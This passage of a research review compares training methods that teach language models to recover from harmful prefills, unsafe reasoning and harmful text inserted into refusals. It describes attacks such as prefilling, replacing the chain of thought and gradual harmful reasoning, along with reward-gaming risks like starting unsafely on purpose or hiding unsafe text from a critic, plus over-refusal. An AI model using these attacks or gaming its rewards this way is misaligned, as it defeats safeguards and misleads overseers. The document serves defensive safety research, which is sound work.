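$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(1 - \pi(y_t \in R \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $Q$ is a collection of harmful texts chosen by the developer, and $R$ is a list of recovery tokens, such as those that begin "Sorry" or "I cannot". The expression in the inner brackets is the chance that the next token is not on the list. $\mu$ sets the penalty's strength, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, weakens it at later positions.

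Beyond the harm horizon, the best response to this penalty has a simple form. If the base model writes a recovery token with probability $p_0$, the trained model should write one with probability $p$, where

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \log \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{t-1}.$$

The penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. If the base chance is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. Adding 3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^3$, or about 20, which raises the chance to 17%. Adding 5 multiplies them by about 148, which raises the chance to 60%. If the base chance is one in a million, reaching even odds takes a shift of nearly 14. Young acknowledges that the penalty needed deep inside a harmful answer may be impractically large.

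These changes take the model further from its base version, so Young expects deeper alignment to reduce fluency or knowledge somewhat. At a single position, a shift of 3 produces a KL divergence of 0.33, and a shift of 5 produces 2.1. With $\gamma = 1$, a shift of 5 at each of 500 positions would add up to a divergence of more than 1,000. A smaller $\gamma$ reduces the total but also makes recovery less likely at later tokens. With $\mu = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the chance of recovery is 60% at the first token, 6% at the hundredth and barely above the original 1% at the five-hundredth.

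The size of that drawback is less certain than the formula suggests. The result gives the recovery penalty and the KL penalty the same weight after each piece of harmful text. In Young's objective, however, the KL penalty averages over the model's own writing, where harmful beginnings are rare, so it would hardly restrain changes to what the model writes after them. The practical drawback would come mostly from shared parameters, because training the model to break off harmful text may also make it break off other text. Qi and colleagues found only a small effect of that kind.

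Defining recovery by a list of tokens is a bigger weakness. The token "I" can begin "I cannot help" or "I will now explain the next step". A model could lower the penalty by writing "I" more often and then continuing with the harmful answer. A list could also miss good recoveries, such as a sentence that begins "However" or "On reflection". Safety recovery examples avoid most of this problem because they train the model on the whole refusal. Young's paper proposes the penalty but reports no experiments.

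### Practising on flawed reasoning

Peng and colleagues, who found that 200 words of another model's reasoning could make an answer much safer or more dangerous, used the same kind of text for training. Their method, RECAP, gives a reasoning model a bad start and rewards it for reaching a good answer anyway:

1. For a harmful request, a model with weak safety training writes several chains of thought. A classifier selects an unsafe one, and the first 500 words become the prefill.
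2. For a harmless request that sounds harmful, the prefill comes from a model that has learned to refuse too much, so the reasoning heads towards a needless refusal.
3. The model being trained continues the reasoning 16 times and writes an answer each time.
4. Judge models reward safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.
5. Training changes the probabilities only of tokens after the prefill, so the model doesn't learn to write the flawed reasoning.

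Half of the safety requests get a prefill, and the rest don't. The training set has 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that sound harmful and 3,000 mathematics problems, which never get a prefill. The method needs no new training algorithm. It uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and the best comparison is therefore with DAPO on the same requests without prefills. Higher scores are better in every row:

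| Test | Llama-8B before | DAPO | RECAP | Qwen-14B before | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| StrongREJECT with unsafe prefill | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| MATH500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

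Both models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary training already made them safe on plain requests, so RECAP could add little there. It raised safety by 18 to 20 points when the reasoning started badly, and by 14 to 16 on WildJailbreak, which has no inserted reasoning. Ordinary training also made the Llama model refuse more harmless requests, and RECAP reversed this. The over-cautious prefills probably helped, because they gave the model practice at overriding needless caution.

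The prefills may also help by making more requests useful for training. DAPO discards a request when all 16 attempts succeed, since there are no failures to compare them with. After ordinary training, the Llama model gave unsafe answers to about 3% of plain StrongREJECT requests and 21% of those with a prefill. If every request had the same chance of failure, all 16 answers would be safe for 61% of requests without a prefill, compared with 2% of those with one.

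Peng and colleagues varied three parts of the method with the Llama model. Longer prefills generally improved safety up to 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness fell. Adding prefills to more of the harmful requests also helped at first, then made results worse. When every harmful request had one, the model no longer practised starting its own reasoning safely. Whether the prefill contained harmful or safe reasoning mattered most. The model trained with safe prefills did worse than with none, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given.

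The researchers also tested attacks aimed at RECAP itself. In one, the attacker replaces the whole chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, so the model has to answer at once. The Llama model trained with RECAP gave safe answers to 98.1% of requests, compared with 70.3% for the one trained with DAPO. In another, the attacker waits for the model to recover, tells it to ignore the discussion so far and inserts the unsafe reasoning again. After three rounds, the figures were 97.4% and 69.7%. Attacks on the request were more successful. One that optimises extra text in the request got unsafe answers 12% of the time after RECAP training, compared with 29% after ordinary training.

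RECAP needs no extra software after training, but it can make the model's outputs longer, which takes more compute. On StrongREJECT, the Qwen model's outputs averaged 371 tokens with DAPO and 554 with RECAP, mostly because its answers were longer. The increase was about 12% on WildJailbreak, and outputs on MATH500 became slightly shorter.

### The model's own mistakes

RECAP uses a fixed set of prefills taken from other models. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these prefills cover only a small part of what can go wrong, because a model makes its own kinds of mistake and these change during training. Its method collects unsafe reasoning from the model as it is being trained.

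A second model, the guard, reads each chain of thought and, at every token, labels the reasoning so far as safe or unsafe. If two labels in a row are unsafe, the method cuts the chain at the first unsafe token and stores the beginning. In later rounds, the model has to continue from a stored beginning and earns a reward of 1 if its answer is safe and, for harmless requests, also helpful. The store has a fixed size, and new failures replace the oldest ones, so it reflects the model's recent mistakes. When the store is empty, training goes back to ordinary requests.

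Dongcheng Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 3,000 requests, half of them harmless. The figures below are the average percentage of safe responses over four collections of jailbreaks:

| Model | Before | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47 | 75 | 78 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49 | 86 | 91 | 94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55 | 82 | 80 | 92 |

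Self-ReSET did best in all three models, though its lead over RECAP was small in the Llama model. It had no consistent advantage on plain harmful requests. The trained models answered at least 96% of harmless XSTest requests, and their mathematics scores showed no large drop.

RECAP's poor result on Qwen3-8B warrants some caution because it comes from a rival team's version of the method. Peng and colleagues found that RECAP beat DAPO by about 10 points on both WildJailbreak and Fortress, a set of jailbreaks written by experts, in their own experiments with the smaller Qwen3-4B. *Self-ReSET* reports RECAP slightly behind DAPO on both benchmarks with Qwen3-8B. The two experiments used different training requests and may have used different settings.

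The source of the unsafe text should matter for two reasons. First, a model that tends to excuse a request as fiction needs practice at abandoning that excuse, and another model's reasoning may never contain it. Second, models can sometimes tell that they didn't write a prefill, so training on other models' reasoning may teach them to recover only from text that looks unlike their own.

But the experiments don't isolate this effect, because Self-ReSET also cuts the reasoning where it first turns unsafe, instead of after 500 words, and keeps replacing its examples. A fairer test would use the same cutting rule and number of examples, and vary only whether the text comes from the model itself or a different one. Practice on other models' reasoning is still relevant to prefill attacks, since an attacker's prefill is also text the model didn't write. A developer could easily combine the two sources.

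The guard is another limitation because it labels text by how it looks. As the password example showed, the step that makes harm likely can look innocent, and failures that the guard misses never enter the store. Dongcheng Zhang and colleagues tested such cases with reasoning in which a harmful aim enters gradually, through steps that seem harmless. Self-ReSET did clearly better than RECAP, but most of these attacks still succeeded. The distilled Llama model gave a safe response 37% of the time after Self-ReSET and 10.5% after RECAP, while the distilled Qwen model did so 23.5% and 2% of the time.

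### Harmful text inside a refusal

The methods so far mostly assume that a trajectory starts badly, but a short piece of harmful text inserted into an ordinary refusal can also make the rest of the response harmful. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reports success rates above 75% for this attack on the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and proposes training against it.

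For each harmful request, the training procedure takes a refusal and picks 32 random positions in it. At each one, it cuts the refusal and adds the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. It then looks for the version from which the current model is most likely to go on with the harm, using the score

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\log \pi(\text{harmful continuation}) - \max_{j} \frac{1}{n_j}\log \pi(\text{refusal}_j).$$

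The first term is the average log-probability per token of the next $n$ tokens of the harmful answer. The second is the same average for the likeliest of four short refusals, where $n_j$ is the length of refusal $j$. A high score means that the harmful continuation is much more likely per token than any of the refusals. The procedure selects the version with the highest score and trains the model to write the full refusal from there. Half of the loss comes from ordinary harmless examples.

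Lyu and colleagues compared this with safety recovery examples that always used 50 tokens of harmful text at the start of the answer. These are the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B on HEx-PHI:

| Training | Inserted into a refusal, 50 tokens | 100 tokens | At the start, 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More plain refusals | 80.4% | 85.8% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from the start | 22.3% | 34.3% | 9.0% | 20.9% |
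| Recovery from the worst insertion | 3.4% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 21.2% |

Training a model to recover at the start also reduced the success rate of insertion attacks, which the model had never seen, from 80% to 22%. The paper describes this transfer as poor, and it is poor compared with training on insertions directly. Still, a model that learns to turn back at one position seems to learn something about turning back elsewhere.

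Insertion training did equally well or better on both attacks in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the success rate of insertions to between 0.3% and 6.6% but was worse against prefills at the start, which succeeded 14% to 29% of the time compared with 7% to 23%. In Llama-2, it also cut the success rate from 34.5% to 2.5% for an attack that optimises text in the request. That comparison is with the original model, so it is unclear whether simpler recovery training would have done as well. The main results include no over-refusal test.

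The search takes some computation, since it must score 32 harmful continuations and 128 refusals for each training example. It also tries only 32 random positions for one harmful answer, so an attacker may be able to find a much worse one. Lyu and colleagues present it as a first attempt, not a finished defence.

### The methods side by side

The gains in this table come from different models, tests and judges, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Even the same attack can produce very different results. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2's chat version complied 57% of the time after 40 harmful tokens. The version that Lyu and colleagues trained on more plain refusals complied 80% of the time after 50.

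| Method | Source of unsafe text | Training signal | Depth tested | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety recovery examples | Fixed harmful answers | Copy a refusal | 40 tokens, later 500 | Attack success 57.0% to 4.5% at 40 tokens | Slightly less preferred answers |
| Reset token | Unsafe answers in a safety dataset | Copying, then DPO | Wherever the answer turns unsafe | Unsafe answers 5.2% to 1.5% in Llama | A second's delay on harmful requests |
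| Deleting a chosen number of tokens | Insertions, then the model's own text | Copying, then rewards | Middle of the answer | Attack success 81% to 3% in Llama 3 8B | Software that holds back and deletes text |
| Recovery penalty | Any harmful texts | Penalty at each token | No experiment | Chance of recovery 1% to 60% with a shift of 5 | Divergence of 2.1 per token |
| RECAP | Other models' reasoning | Reward for the answer | 200 words, or the whole chain | Safe answers 79.2% to 98.7% after a prefill, compared with DAPO | Longer answers to harmful requests |
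| Self-ReSET | The model's own reasoning | Reward for the answer | Several lengths of its own reasoning | Safe responses to jailbreaks 75% to 91% in Qwen-7B, compared with DAPO | A guard model during training |
| Insertion training | Harmful text inside refusals | Copy a refusal | 100 tokens | Attack success 22.3% to 3.4%, compared with recovery from the start | 160 scores per example |

### New depths and new styles

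A model may learn to recover only from text that resembles its training examples. For example, after training only on 50-token beginnings, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.2% of the time when the attacker also used 50 tokens, but 29.0% of the time when the attacker used 100. Varying the length in training, as Qi and colleagues did, is easy and should help, but the 500-token results suggest that it doesn't remove the problem.

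RECAP's high scores on the prefilled test are weaker evidence than they seem that the model can recover from long prefills, because the test uses 200 words and training used 500. The attack that replaces the entire chain is a better test. The timing of the model's self-questioning also suggests that it didn't merely learn to react to the place where the prefill ends. Only 31% of the first signs that it was questioning its reasoning came in the first quarter of its own text, and 12% came in the last quarter. If it were only reacting to the end of the prefill, nearly all of them would have come at the beginning.

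The style of the prefills seems to make little difference, at least when the reasoning is obviously unsafe. Training Qwen3-4B with prefills from a small Llama model gave almost the same results as training it with prefills from a distilled Qwen model. The improvement on WildJailbreak, which involves no inserted text, also suggests that the ability to recover is fairly general. The main evidence against this comes from the gradual attacks in the *Self-ReSET* experiments, where models that had learned to turn back from dangerous-looking reasoning usually failed to do so when the reasoning didn't look dangerous.

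### Starting badly on purpose

If correction earns a full reward, a model has less incentive to begin safely. In the reward table for deleting text, a model that writes something unsafe and successfully corrects it earns 1, the same as a model that was safe throughout. If 95% of its corrections succeed and the rest receive −0.2, its average reward is $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.94$, only 0.06 less than if it had avoided the mistake.

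RECAP and Self-ReSET reward only the answer, so a refusal gets the same reward whether the reasoning before it was safe or unsafe. Like ordinary reinforcement learning on answers, this doesn't encourage the model to start with unsafe reasoning, but does little to discourage it. Methods that train the model to copy refusals have a partial safeguard, because they leave the unsafe text out of the loss and usually mix in examples that start safely. RECAP's experiments show that this mix helps, since safety fell when every harmful request in training was paired with reasoning that started unsafely.

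The usual measures can improve even when a model reasons unsafely more often. *Self-ReSET* reports a recovery rate, the share of trajectories with unsafe reasoning that still end in a safe answer. Suppose unsafe reasoning rises from 10% to 20% of trajectories while the recovery rate rises from 50% to 90%. Harmful answers would then fall from 5% to 2% of trajectories. The extra unsafe reasoning still matters if someone can read it, stop the model before it recovers, or forbid the reset token. Researchers should therefore also report how often a model starts reasoning unsafely without any prefill.

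Rewarding a corrected answer less than one that was safe from the start would restore the incentive to avoid going wrong at all. The reward for correction can't be too low, or the model may gain little by correcting itself. A reward of 0.7 for a successful correction and −1 for leaving the harm in place would still give it a strong reason to do so. But if a critic has to find unsafe text before it can lower the reward, training would also push the model to make that text harder to spot. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect in the small Gemini training run described earlier.

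### Text that someone has already read

Correction doesn't help if the harmful part has already reached the user. Safety recovery examples and insertion training leave the unsafe text in the answer, so their benefit depends on how much the model wrote before stopping.

Deleting text solves this only if the service waits before showing it. Sel and colleagues suggest holding back a small part of the output, which works as long as the model never deletes more than that. If the service holds back 50 tokens and the model deletes 200, the user has already seen 150 of them. A full reset can happen at any point, so the service would have to hold back the entire answer to be certain that the user never sees the discarded text. Neither method protects against someone who runs an open model, because they see every token and can stop the model from writing the reset token.

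Reasoning models have an advantage here if the developer keeps the reasoning private, because a recovery inside the chain of thought then takes some computation but exposes nothing. If the developer shows the reasoning, every such successful recovery is also what *Chain of Risk* calls a leak, an unsafe chain of thought followed by a safe answer.

### Interrupting harmless work

A model that has learned to stop partway through a harmful answer may also stop when nothing is wrong. This can happen at any point in the answer, so there are more chances for a false alarm than if the model could refuse only at the start. If a model wrongly stopped once every 10,000 tokens on average, it would interrupt about 18% of 2,000-token answers. On a long task, stopping halfway can also be worse than either finishing or never starting. Young also notes that it may sometimes be better to complete an answer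 and add context than to refuse in the middle.

The available results are mostly reassuring. Models with the reset token almost never used it outside safety tests, and neither RECAP nor Self-ReSET reduced mathematics scores much. But the over-refusal tests in these papers use short requests, such as those in XSTest, while the risk grows with length and with subjects that resemble harmful ones. A long report on fraud prevention or a review of insecure code would be a harder test. The reset token did worse when Peng and colleagues tried it on the distilled Llama model. With the token, the model answered only 75% of harmless XSTest requests helpfully, compared with 92% with RECAP. It was also less safe after an unsafe prefill, scoring 67.5% compared with 98.7%.

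RECAP is the only one of these methods that gives the model direct practice at recovering from too much caution. This seems worth copying. With very little effort, developers could add half-written refusals of harmless requests, paired with helpful answers, to the safety recovery examples.

### Small models

The largest model trained in any of these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and most have 7 to 9 billion. RECAP's gains after an unsafe prefill were about as large at 14 billion as at 8 billion, which is encouraging but covers a very narrow range of sizes. Dongcheng Zhang and colleagues suggest that better reasoners benefit more from practising on their own mistakes, but their three models also differ in training, so this is hard to judge.

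Larger and more carefully trained models may recognise harm better, which should make recovery easier to teach, but they also make fewer mistakes to learn from. If the guard flagged one chain of thought in 1,000, a developer who sampled 16 responses to each of 1,500 harmful requests would collect only 24 unsafe beginnings. To get enough, the developer would need harder requests, many more samples, or text from earlier versions of the model. Text from earlier versions would be closer to the model's own style than another model's reasoning would be, but it would contain mistakes that the current model may no longer make.
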